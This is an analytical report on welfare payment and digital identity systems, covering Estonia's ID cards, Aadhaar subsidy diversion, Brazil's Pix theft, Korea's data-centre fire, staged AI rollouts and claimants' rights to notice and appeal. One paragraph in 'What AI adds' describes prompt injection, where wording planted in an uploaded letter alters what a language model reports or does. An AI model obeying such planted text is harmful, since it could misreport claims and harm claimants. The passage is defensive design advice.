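### How Estonia replaced its ID card certificates

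Estonia's ID card contains a chip with a private key, a secret number that lets the holder prove her identity and sign documents online. Other people check the signature with a matching public key. In August 2017, researchers led by a Czech university warned the government that the chips generated weak keys, which meant that someone with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one. About 750,000 cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people.

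The government announced the flaw on 5 September, within a week of the warning, although it had no remedy yet and an election with online voting was a month away. It closed the public directory of keys to make an attack harder. Engineers then wrote an update that gave the cards a different type of key. People could install the update at home or at a police office. On 3 November the government suspended the certificates, which confirm that the keys are valid, on all cards that still had the flaw. So many people tried to update their cards that officials gave priority to those who needed them for work, such as doctors. Everyone else had until the end of March 2018 to update.

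Estonia was lucky that researchers found the flaw first, and officials knew of no case in which anyone had exploited it. But the response also depended on earlier design choices. The government could cancel a certificate and issue a new one remotely, but it could not have replaced a person's fingerprints. The card still worked as a physical ID, and many people could sign in by phone instead.

### Storing less and separating identifiers

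*A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) recommends designs that limit the damage from a leak. It advises against building a biometric database where a safer method would work, and suggests that a code might replace an iris scan for refugees collecting food. It also favours credentials that the issuer can revoke, and that let people prove one fact, such as their age, without showing the rest of the card. The researchers, who work at Google, based the framework on 37 real and fictional products, then tried it on ten of the company's own product reviews. Their advice therefore rests on expert judgment, and they did not measure whether it reduced breaches.

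India adopted part of this approach days after the reporter bought her login. UIDAI announced a 16-digit virtual ID, which people can give out instead of their Aadhaar number and replace whenever they like. It also introduced tokens, codes that differ for each organisation. If a pension office stores only its own token for a widow, a thief who steals the office's files can't use that token to find her in a hospital's records.

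Tokens help less if the files also contain names and dates of birth, because software like that described earlier can link the records without a shared number. The agency therefore needs to delete data it no longer uses. After an identity check, for example, it can keep the result and the date but delete the fingerprint image. It should also limit how many records each login can open in a day, so that one stolen password doesn't expose the whole register.

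If data leaks anyway, the agency should tell the people affected within days what leaked, how someone might misuse it, and what the agency has replaced. Fraudsters imitate breach notices, so a genuine one shouldn't ask for a password or contain a link. Until the agency has replaced the leaked identifiers, it should apply extra checks to any request to change an affected person's bank details.

### Subsidies paid into unknown accounts

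India routes many benefit payments using a table that links each Aadhaar number to one bank. When another bank registers a link for the same person, later payments go to that bank instead.

In 2017 this rule diverted cooking-gas subsidies on a large scale. The telephone company Airtel was using Aadhaar to verify its mobile customers, as the government required. According to The Wire, Airtel's retailers used the same check to open accounts at Airtel Payments Bank without the customers' informed consent. Business Today's *Airtel Payments Bank Fined for Aadhaar Misuse* (2017) reports that some of these accounts were also linked to Aadhaar in the same way. Subsidies then went to accounts that many people didn't know they had.

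The payment system would have recorded these as successful payments, since each went to a valid account in the right person's name. Firstpost reported that the diversion came to light when customers complained about where their subsidy was going. Its article *UIDAI notifies Airtel for opening its customers' payment bank accounts* (2017) shows that UIDAI had acted on complaints by 22 September, but UIDAI did not suspend Airtel's licence to verify customers until mid-December.

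Reports of the total differ. Firstpost gives 1.9 billion rupees in the accounts of 3.1 million customers, while MacroScan gives 1.67 billion rupees and 4.7 million customers over two months. Airtel promised to return the money with interest to the original accounts. UIDAI fined it 25 million rupees, less than 2 percent of either total.

The Wire's *Aadhaar Mess* argues that the government, UIDAI and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the payment network, share the blame with Airtel. That seems right, because Airtel could divert the money only by using a system that accepted a new link without asking the recipient.

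Firstpost's *Airtel-LPG subsidy row* (2017) reports that UIDAI then told banks to get a beneficiary's explicit consent before changing the account that receives her benefits. But the bank that gains her payments still records her consent. It would be safer for the benefits agency to ask her itself, using contact details it held before the request, and to keep paying the old account until she confirms. If the old account has closed or she doesn't reply, a caseworker should contact her, because the safeguard could otherwise leave her unpaid.

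### A 0.1 percent misdirection rate

In the example programme, a 0.1 percent misdirection rate leaves 1,000 of the million households unpaid each month. That number depends as much on how long each error lasts as on how often errors occur. If each wrong link takes four months to correct, 250 new ones a month are enough to keep 1,000 households unpaid. Correcting each one within a month would reduce the number to 250.

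Phoning 1,000 randomly chosen households would turn up only about one misdirected payment. The agency will find more by checking recent account changes. If 5,000 households change accounts each month and all 250 new errors are among them, 5 percent of the changes are wrong. A random sample of 400 changes would contain about 20 errors, and the agency could use it to estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points. The agency should also look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of recipients moving to the same bank in one week. Doing so would probably have exposed the Airtel accounts early.

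At 100 a household, the missing payments total 100,000 a month, or 0.1 percent of what the programme pays out. The agency can afford to pay those households again immediately and then try to recover the original money. It shouldn't make them wait for the recovery, which often fails.

### Theft and refunds on Brazil's Pix

In one night in mid-2025, thieves used Pix, Brazil's instant payment network, to take hundreds of millions of reais from financial institutions. They got in through C&M, a software company that connects institutions to the central bank. According to The Gleaner's *Police in Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025), police said a C&M employee had admitted selling his credentials. One institution lost more than 540 million reais (about $100 million), and by early July the authorities had blocked 270 million. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that the federal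 police later put the total diverted at 813 million reais.

The money came from accounts that institutions use to manage transfers, so customers lost nothing. But the response affected many more people than the theft did. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that intruders accessed six institutions' reserve accounts and that the central bank ordered C&M to cut off institutions' access to its infrastructure. Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025) says the disruption affected Pix at nearly 300 institutions. An official quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* said C&M worked with only about 20, so the two sources may be counting different things. Either way, an agency that pays benefits through one such company needs another way to send payments.

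Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) says that no attack on the central bank's own systems has succeeded. The weak point was an outside company. Since September 2025, institutions that connect through a company like C&M can send no more than 15,000 reais in one Pix transfer. Moving 813 million reais would now take at least 54,200 transfers, giving staff more chance to notice. Bloomberg's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025) reports that the central bank set the same limit for unlicensed institutions and brought forward their deadline for getting a licence. A benefits agency could set much tighter limits because it knows roughly what each household is due.

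Pix also has a refund procedure for ordinary users who are defrauded. The victim's bank notifies the bank that received the money, which blocks whatever is left in the account and investigates. If the receiving bank accepts there was fraud, the victim's bank has 72 hours to request a refund. Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025) reports that in 2025 victims got back an average of only 9.3 percent of the amount they contested. The procedure covered only the first account to receive the money, and thieves quickly moved it on to others.

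A new version of the refund mechanism traces stolen money further. Software maps later transfers, selects those most likely to carry the stolen money and notifies each bank involved. The banks have up to seven days to investigate before refunds begin. In the central bank's illustration, a victim loses 1,000 and the first account is empty, but four requests further along the chain recover 200, 0, 50 and 750, which is the full amount. Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) reports that this version has been running since 11 May 2026, so the 9.3 percent average covers only the old version.

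Fraudsters have also abused the refund procedure. Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026) describes a scam in which false claims make merchants lose money twice. The central bank has extended the time to contest a fraudulent refund from 30 to 80 days. MundoCoop points out that payers also cannot use the procedure to undo their own mistakes, such as a mistyped recipient. An agency that sends a pension to the wrong account by mistake may therefore have to ask the recipient to return it.

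### A fire in South Korea's government data centre

On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were replacing batteries at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which hosts much of South Korea's digital government. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the fire took nearly 22 hours to put out and stopped 647 systems, 436 of them services for the public.

The flames damaged only 96 of the 647 systems. According to Asia Business Daily's *Administrative System Recovery Rate at 7.3%*, staff shut down the other 551 to protect them after the cooling stopped. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 had a separate server ready to take over, and none of the 96 damaged systems did. The fire also destroyed an online drive that held civil servants' work files and had no copy at another site.

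*Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported the government's estimate that restoring the 96 systems would take up to a month. Officials later raised the total count to 709. *South Korea DC fire* (w.media, 2025) reported that 450 of them were working by 23 October, so more than a third were still down after almost four weeks. A monthly benefit could miss a whole payment in that time.

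Some offices kept working by switching to simpler methods. *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Justice, reports that border officers entered visitors' addresses by hand. The disease control agency moved reports of the most dangerous infections to a telephone hotline within hours. By the next day, local health centres were reporting other diseases through an online form that asked only for essential details.

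When the disease system came back on 28 October, the health centres entered the official reports for the outage period. For the diseases compared, the temporary form had captured 3,913 cases, about 95 percent of the 4,098 in the restored system. A benefits agency would need closer agreement because it has to match each payment to a household, not just compare totals. But it could use the same method of recording a few essential details during an outage and reconciling them afterwards.

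### Paying without the system

The simplest emergency plan for an outage is to repeat last month's payments. After each payday, the agency saves an encrypted copy of the names, accounts and amounts at another site. If the system is down on the next payday, the bank pays from that copy.

Suppose that in the example programme, 5,000 households have become entitled since the last payday and 5,000 have stopped qualifying. Paying from the old list leaves the new households waiting and sends 500,000 to those that no longer qualify. Paying nobody withholds 97 million from 970,000 entitled households. Before an outage, the agency should get ministers' approval to pay from the old list and any legal authority it needs. Without them, officials may be afraid to authorise payments they can't check.

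The agency also needs to rehearse the plan. Once a year, staff in one district could pay everyone from the saved copy with the main system disconnected. They would find out whether anyone knows the encryption password, whether the bank accepts the file, and how people who collect cash will get it. To find out whether the full backup works, engineers should also restore it on separate machines, produce a payment file from it and compare that with the real one.

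### What AI adds

Training a risk model usually means copying years of claims, linked to income and other records, into one place. That copy may hold more information about each household than any single register, and engineers may work on it without the live system's protections. The agency can replace names and identity numbers with random codes before training. Once it has tested the model and saved what an auditor needs, it can delete the copy.

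An outside supplier that runs the model also needs access to claims, so attackers could get in through its staff and passwords, as they did at C&M. The agency should give the supplier only the fields the model uses, set its access to expire, and be able to end that access without stopping payments. If the supplier's service goes down, the agency should keep processing claims without a score, and staff can check a sample of them later.

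Documents pose a new risk with language models because a model processes instructions and evidence as the same kind of text. Wording in an uploaded letter can therefore change what the model reports or does. If a landlord or a paid adviser wrote the letter, the claimant may be unaware of the wording. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls such a failure a cross-layer cascade, because a fault in one part of a system, such as a poisoned document, leads to an action in another. It recommends controlling what an AI system may do as well as what it may read. In a benefits office, a model that summarises letters should not be able to approve a claim or change bank account details, and the caseworker should see the original letter.

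AI can also help attackers work faster, for example by searching software for flaws or writing messages that trick staff into giving up their passwords. That leaves an agency less time to repair a known flaw. Estonia had about nine weeks between the researchers' warning and the suspension of its certificates. An agency that discovers a similar flaw now should plan for much less time, so it should decide in advance who can suspend a credential and how people will get paid while it is suspended.

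## Rolling out in stages with a rule for stopping

Once a new system affects people's payments, claimants may give up on a confusing form, and staff may fall behind. Tests on old records and planted cases can't reveal these problems. An agency has to use the system on real cases to find them, so it should start with few enough people that it can quickly correct any harm.

| Stage | What the agency learns | Who decides whether to go on | What must be true |
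|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside existing decisions | Where the system and staff disagree, and who is right | The head of the benefits service | The system wrongly stops no more people than staff do, overall or in any group |
| Pilot with real cases and a comparison group | How claimants and staff respond, and how many entitled people lose out | A panel outside the project team | Any rise in exclusion is within the limit, and a full renewal cycle has passed |
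| Extension by area | Whether the results hold elsewhere and at higher volume | The same panel, before each new area | Areas already using the system have no growing backlog |
| Full use | Whether the gains justify the running cost and remaining errors | Ministers | The agency has published the results and can still go back to the old process |

During silent running, the new system processes real claims, but staff don't see its output and decide every claim as before. Investigators need to examine only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the example programme runs a new check silently on 10,000 renewals. Staff stop 200 of them and the system would stop 250, with 100 in common. Of the 100 households that only staff stopped, 70 turn out to be entitled, as do 90 of the 150 that only the system would have stopped. The system would therefore have wrongly stopped 20 more households than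 staff did, or 0.2 percent of renewals. Some of the 100 cases in common may be wrong too, but they don't affect this difference.

The agency needs a pilot to learn whether staff will trust the output too much or claimants will fail to answer a new letter, since silent running can't show either. It should choose the pilot offices at random, because offices that volunteer may be better run than the rest. It should also measure the other offices in the same way at the same time.

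The panel needs the power to refuse expansion to a new area, and it shouldn't rely only on figures from the people running the system. A supplier paid for each area it takes on has a reason to report that the last one went well.

### Andhra Pradesh's smartcards

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh shows how a gradual rollout can work. In 2010 it began introducing smartcards in eight districts to pay pensions and the wages of workers on a rural public works scheme. Each card was linked to the holder's fingerprints and a bank account. An agent in the village checked the fingerprints on a portable machine and paid out the cash. Many workers had previously collected their wages from a post office.

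Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state to randomise the order of the rollout, and published the results in 2016 in *Building State Capacity*. The experiment covered 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. The state introduced the cards in 112 of them and delayed the cards in the other 45 for comparison until the researchers had finished their surveys, about two years later.

In the sub-districts with smartcards, leakage from the wage scheme fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent. Households' earnings from it rose by 24 percent, while government spending on it didn't change significantly. Workers spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Pension leakage fell by 2.8 points, or 47 percent. The share of households with someone working on the scheme rose by about 7 points, so the cards don't seem to have shut people out.

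These averages cover everyone in the sub-districts, with or without a card, and after two years only about half of the payments there used the new system. People without cards could still get paid, and officials could use the manual overrides described earlier when a fingerprint check wasn't possible. Jharkhand, by contrast, moved quickly to online checks without a manual override.

Because the state let people collect payments without a card, dishonest officials could still claim payments in the names of those who didn't have one. The state accepted less control over fraud to lower the risk of excluding recipients. Muralidharan and colleagues now recommend that governments use biometric checks mainly to improve recipients' experience, and give less priority to saving money.

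The smartcards did not use machine learning, and the state changed both who paid out the money and how they checked recipients' identity. Some of the benefit, especially the time saved, may have come from having a payment agent in the village. An agency that copied only the fingerprint check could not expect the same results.

### Indiana's welfare automation

The American state of Indiana also introduced its system area by area, but with much worse results. In December 2006 it gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run SNAP, cash aid for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid. The state wanted to reduce fraud and administrative costs and let people apply online or by phone. It kept the final say on eligibility. About 1,500 of the 2,200 employees at the responsible agency moved to IBM's call centres.

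Each family used to have a local caseworker who guided it through the forms. In the new system, a computer put tasks in a queue and callers spoke to a different person each time. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters didn't explain what was wrong. One woman missed a phone interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she had called to explain.

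The state began using the system in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, then added 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 more that May. It stopped expanding the system in January 2009, when 59 of its 92 counties, with 48 percent of the caseload, were using it.

Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, measured the effects using records of nearly 3 million recipients. They compared enrolment in the automated counties with that in counties that never switched, leaving out the two most populous because they were too different from the rest. SNAP enrolment trends in the two groups had been almost the same for 18 years before the change.

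| Programme | Enrolment after one year, relative to other counties | Longer-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP (food aid) | 15% lower | 3% lower four years after the system ended, but not statistically significant |
| TANF (cash aid) | 24% lower | Gone six years after the rollout began |
| Medicaid (health insurance) | 4% lower | Still 2% lower four years after the system ended |

TANF recipients had to renew most often and report every change in income, so they had the most chances to fail. The effects were similar among people who received all three benefits, which suggests the differences came mostly from the programmes' procedures, not from who was enrolled.

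Some of the people who left SNAP in the automated counties may not have been entitled to it, but as a group they were poorer than those who left elsewhere. Their incomes over three years were 7.9 percent lower, and their households were 5.1 percent more likely to include a disabled person.

Meanwhile, better-off people became less likely to join. As a result, the average income of remaining SNAP recipients fell by 2.8 percent. An agency that looked only at this average might have concluded that the system was directing help to the neediest people. It has to study the people who leave separately from those who join.

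The size of the effects is less certain than the table suggests, because the system reached whole groups of neighbouring counties at once, and a factory closure in one region could affect many of them. When Wu and Meyer treated the state as six regions instead of separate counties, the effects on SNAP and TANF over the first three years were significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect on Medicaid was no longer significant, which makes the lasting loss of Medicaid the least certain of these findings.

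### Why staging by county didn't prevent the harm

Indiana added counties before it could have known how well the system worked. Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year, so if renewals were spread evenly, only about 42 percent of recipients in the first 12 counties had come up for renewal when the next 27 counties joined five months later. When the last 20 joined two months after that, about 17 percent of recipients in the group of 27 had come up for renewal since joining.

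There were already warning signs. Call centres were overwhelmed soon after the first counties switched, and about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007. Six months after the switch, before the last group joined, the share of people receiving SNAP in the first 12 counties had fallen by 10 percent. The state had monthly enrolment figures for every county, so it could have compared them.

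The recession meant more people needed food aid, so raw SNAP rates in the later counties fell by 3 percent or less in the first six months. Without the comparison counties, the problem could have looked minor.

The stages also weren't separate, because staff in all the automated counties worked from a centralised queue. Each new group of counties added to the load on the earlier ones. According to figures Wu and Meyer cite, nearly 283,000 documents were unprocessed or lost by early 2009. Some call centre workers recommended refusals early because that made their work appear more timely. A progress report based only on closed cases would have counted those refusals as successes.

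Stopping the expansion also left 59 counties on the system. The state and IBM spent months on a plan to correct the system's problems, and the state did not end the contract until December 2009. By then, the first counties had been using the system for more than two years. Going back was difficult because most of the local agency's staff had moved to IBM before the first county switched.

Texas stopped much sooner. In 2005 it hired the consultancy Accenture to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance. After a rollout in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases, the state cancelled the contract in 2007. Thousands of families still suffered, but the failure didn't spread to the other counties.

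### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a machine-learning model more carefully and then dropped it. Smart Check gave each welfare application a risk score and selected which ones investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

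The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each characteristic affects the score.

A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to remove some characteristics from the model but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it called the model disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. De Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed to the project because it feared another scandal.

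The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The news organisation Lighthouse Reports checked the results using data from the city and describes them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

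The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model therefore had to improve on a process that was also biased, but in a different direction.

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
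|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. If the share of applications that need investigation differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't produce equal results across groups on all of these measures. An agency should therefore choose its measure before the pilot. Otherwise it could search the results for one that the model passes.

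Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. Among training cases that had needed investigation, its engineers gave more weight to applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. For cases that had not needed investigation, they did the reverse. This removed most of the gap between the nationalities, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

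The city then used the adjusted model on all new applications for about three months in 2023. This time, investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements or visit their homes. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Investigations increased, but the chance of finding something worth investigating was almost the same as when caseworkers chose the cases. In November 2023 the city announced that it would drop the model.

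The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. It's less clear why the bias reversed. Applicants may have changed between the two tests, or the adjustment may have fitted the older data too closely. Some of the difference could also be chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

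The city couldn't separate these explanations because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared their selections with the model's for similar applicants in the same months.

The pilot still served its main purpose. The project team knew that the city would cancel the model if it couldn't correct the bias, and the city cancelled it before making it permanent. However, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. Another city that relied on this entry could repeat the experiment without learning how Amsterdam's ended.

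### The UK's test on Universal Credit

Britain is now testing a similar use of AI on a much larger benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes or out of work. The department calls this a limited live test and says staff will make all decisions.

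The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that existing reviews check whether a claimant receives too much or too little, or whether there may be fraud. A model that selects cases for review could therefore help people the department underpays, but only if it is trained to find them. If the department measures success by the overpayments it stops, the model will tend to miss people who are owed money.

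The Department for Work and Pensions has said what the model is for and who decides, but there are no published results yet. Most available evidence is about an older model that assesses requests for advances, the loans people can get while they wait for their first payment. The department told parliament that this older model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Staff rejected about 7,000 requests that it had identified as high-risk, so the average saving was at most about £700 each. The department added that wider improvements to its controls had prevented much more fraud.

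The older model's fairness record is also mixed. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis that found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, and released the analysis only after a freedom of information request. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, a later assessment found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected, and had too little data on most other protected characteristics to test for discrimination.

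The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, was more positive about the department's general methods. The auditors found that the department pilots and refines new ideas before scaling them up, but could apply good practice more consistently.

The department could make the new test informative by reviewing a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects. It should then publish the share of claims in each group with an overpayment or an underpayment, and how many people lost money while under review. Before extending the model, it should collect the missing data on race, disability and other characteristics, with claimants' consent. It should also announce now what result would end the test, because that will be harder to agree on once staff have organized their work around the model.

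### Working out a stopping rule

Suppose the present process in the example programme wrongly stops 1 percent of entitled households, and the agency wants to know if a new system raises that to 2 percent. In full use, that increase would stop another 9,700 households. The number of households it must check in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

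where *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.02. The answer is about 2,300 households in the pilot and 2,300 in the comparison group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the system has no effect. The 0.84 gives the agency an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase if it is real, so it would still miss one such increase in five.

Smaller increases take much larger samples to detect. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.3 percent would take about 19,800 households in each group. A rise of that size would matter if the agency used the strict limit worked out earlier, 0.3 percent of entitled households. In that case it should also audit the households that the new system stops, as described earlier.

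The formula assumes that the agency assigns each household separately. If it assigns whole offices, it needs more households, because those at one office share the same staff, network and manager. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of households checked at each office and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With *ρ* at 0.02, an invented but modest figure, the numbers are:

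| Households checked per office | Households per group | Offices per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,200 | 160 |
| 100 | 6,900 | 69 |
| 500 | 25,400 | 51 |

The agency needs at least 46 offices in each group, no matter how many households it checks at each office. A pilot in four offices could reveal a broken form or an untrained team, but not whether exclusion had risen from 1 to 2 percent.

The agency also has to decide what to do with an unclear result. Suppose it checks 500 households in each group and finds 5 wrongly stopped in the comparison group and 10 in the pilot. The rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, but the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so the increase isn't statistically significant. The result is consistent with an increase as large as 2.5 points, even though a project manager might report that the pilot found no significant harm.

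Under a better rule, the agency goes on only if there is evidence that the increase is small enough. It moves to the next stage if the whole 95 percent range for the increase is below 1 percentage point. If that condition isn't met and the whole range is above zero, it stops the rollout. Otherwise, it stays at the current stage and checks more households. The table applies this rule to 2,300 households in each group, with 23 wrongly stopped in the comparison group.

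| Wrongly stopped in the pilot | Increase, in percentage points | 95 percent range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 | Go on |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.2 | Stay and check more |
| 46 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Stop |

Like the limit, the rule should apply separately to each group likely to have trouble. The agency also has to decide in advance how often to test the data. If it tests the data five times as they accumulate, each time at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent. The agency can use a stricter standard for the early tests, or accept the extra false alarms because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a missed failure.

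The agency should pause the rollout for some problems without waiting for the survey. It might pause if staff leave more than a tenth of calls unanswered for two weeks, if any document waits more than ten days, or if the system stops a living person's pension because it lists them as dead. These thresholds are invented, but rules like them could have paused Indiana's rollout at 12 counties. To be able to stop, the agency should keep enough trained staff to return every pilot household to the old process within days and pay them any benefits they missed.

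### The cost of delay

A staged rollout can also harm people, because if the new system is better than the old one, everyone outside the pilot has to wait for it. In Andhra Pradesh, workers in the comparison areas went about two years without a system that raised earnings from the scheme by 24 percent elsewhere. But the state couldn't have reached everyone at once, since by then it had converted only half the payments in the first areas. When capacity is limited, some areas have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random adds little delay.

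The trade-off is harder for software that an agency could switch on everywhere in a day. Suppose a new system would either prevent or cause 9,700 missed payments a month in the example programme, and nobody knows which. The agency can launch it for everyone or try it on a tenth of households for six months.

If the system is good, the pilot results in about 52,400 more missed payments than a full launch would, because nine-tenths of households wait six months for the system. If it is bad, the pilot causes about 5,800 missed payments before the agency stops it. A full launch that took a year to reverse would cause 116,400, or about 110,600 more. Launching at once is better only if the chance that the system is good exceeds 110,600 / (110,600 + 52,400), or about 68 percent.

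That threshold depends heavily on how quickly the agency can reverse a full launch. It would be 50 percent if reversal took six months and 81 percent if it took two years, roughly as long as Indiana's first counties used the automated system. Project teams are often at least that confident, which is a reason to have someone else estimate the chance. Silent running can improve the estimate without changing anyone's payment.

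The agency can also reduce the harm from waiting by introducing the helpful parts of a system sooner. If the law allows, it could let the software approve straightforward claims and have staff decide the rest. Entitled people would then get their money faster, and the software couldn't refuse anyone. The software would approve some claims wrongly, but the agency could measure how many by checking a random sample. Staff would have more time for the remaining claims. But they would know that the software hadn't approved those claims, so the agency would need to check whether staff were becoming more likely to refuse them.

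## Notice, explanation and appeal for people refused

A rollout can stay within its exclusion limit and still leave entitled people without money. If the limit in the example programme is 3,000 households, the agency may have that many decisions to correct without knowing which ones are wrong. It relies on those households to come forward, so redress, the process for correcting a decision and making up the loss, has to work for people who have no lawyer and may have just lost their income.

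### Notice before the payment stops

In the 1960s New York City could end a family's welfare payments seven days after warning the family that officials thought it no longer qualified. The family could object in writing to a more senior official, but could get a hearing only after the payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that this violated the constitutional right to due process. The government had to give recipients notice and a hearing on the evidence before ending their payments.

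Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that an entitled person who loses welfare may have nothing else to live on while she waits for the dispute to be resolved, and that the search for food leaves her less able to fight the decision. He didn't think written objections were enough, because many recipients couldn't write well. They had to be able to speak to the decision-maker, present evidence and question witnesses against them. The decision-maker had to be impartial and give reasons.

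In dissent, Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would rarely recover what it paid to ineligible people during a dispute. He expected it to protect itself by investigating applicants for longer before admitting them, which would leave new claimants without help. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend the rule to disability insurance, partly because those payments didn't depend on financial need. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Under that test, if 40 percent of the flags from a record match are wrong, the government has a strong reason to hear from the household before stopping payments.

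A 1988 US law also bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match unless they have verified the match and let the person respond. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* argues that agencies follow such rules in form only, giving a code as the reason and hearing the appeal after the harm is done.

*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit. An agency that decides eligibility again every month, as South Africa does for one of its grants, could present each stopped payment as a new refusal. The person loses the same money either way, so the agency should still warn her before it stops paying. It doesn't need to hold a formal hearing for everyone, because telling a household which car the agency thinks it owns, and asking whether that is right, will settle many cases.

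### Reasons a person can check

Arkansas pays for attendants who help elderly and disabled people dress, wash and eat at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours each person needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says it began setting the hours with a tool called Resource Utilization Groups in January 2016. A nurse entered the answers to 286 questions, and the software sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, when Tammy Dobbs protested at being offered about four hours a day, the assessor replied, "that's what the computer is showing me".

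The department told a court that 53 percent of its 2,643 reassessments in the first four months of 2016 led to no change or more hours of help, Arkansas Online (2016) reported. The other 1,240 or so led to fewer hours. The disabled people who sued in the state courts alleged that they had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. At that rate, someone with 40 hours a week would keep about 23.

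The state couldn't explain the cuts because its own staff didn't understand the calculation. *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers brought the cases, describes an algorithm 16 pages long. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. An outside company had turned the algorithm into software, and The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered during the litigation that the company had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. This error reduced hundreds of people's hours of care.

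In October 2016, a federal judge ruled that Arkansas had not adequately explained to Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old Medicaid recipient, why it was cutting her hours of care. Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* records that she won a permanent injunction on her notice claims. Arkansas Online's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* adds that the judge rejected her claim that the cuts themselves violated due process. The ruling therefore required the state to explain its cuts but not to reverse them. The state rewrote its notices, but Arkansas Online reported that a new lawsuit made the same complaint under a later assessment system.

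An adequate explanation would have listed each of the patient's conditions and the hours of help each one added. Someone with cerebral palsy could then have seen, without hiring a lawyer, that the software did not count the condition. For the example programme, a notice about a matched car might contain the following.

| What the claimant needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and its date | Payments of 100 a month will stop on 1 June |
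| The fact behind it | A car with a registration ending in 482, listed under the claimant's name |
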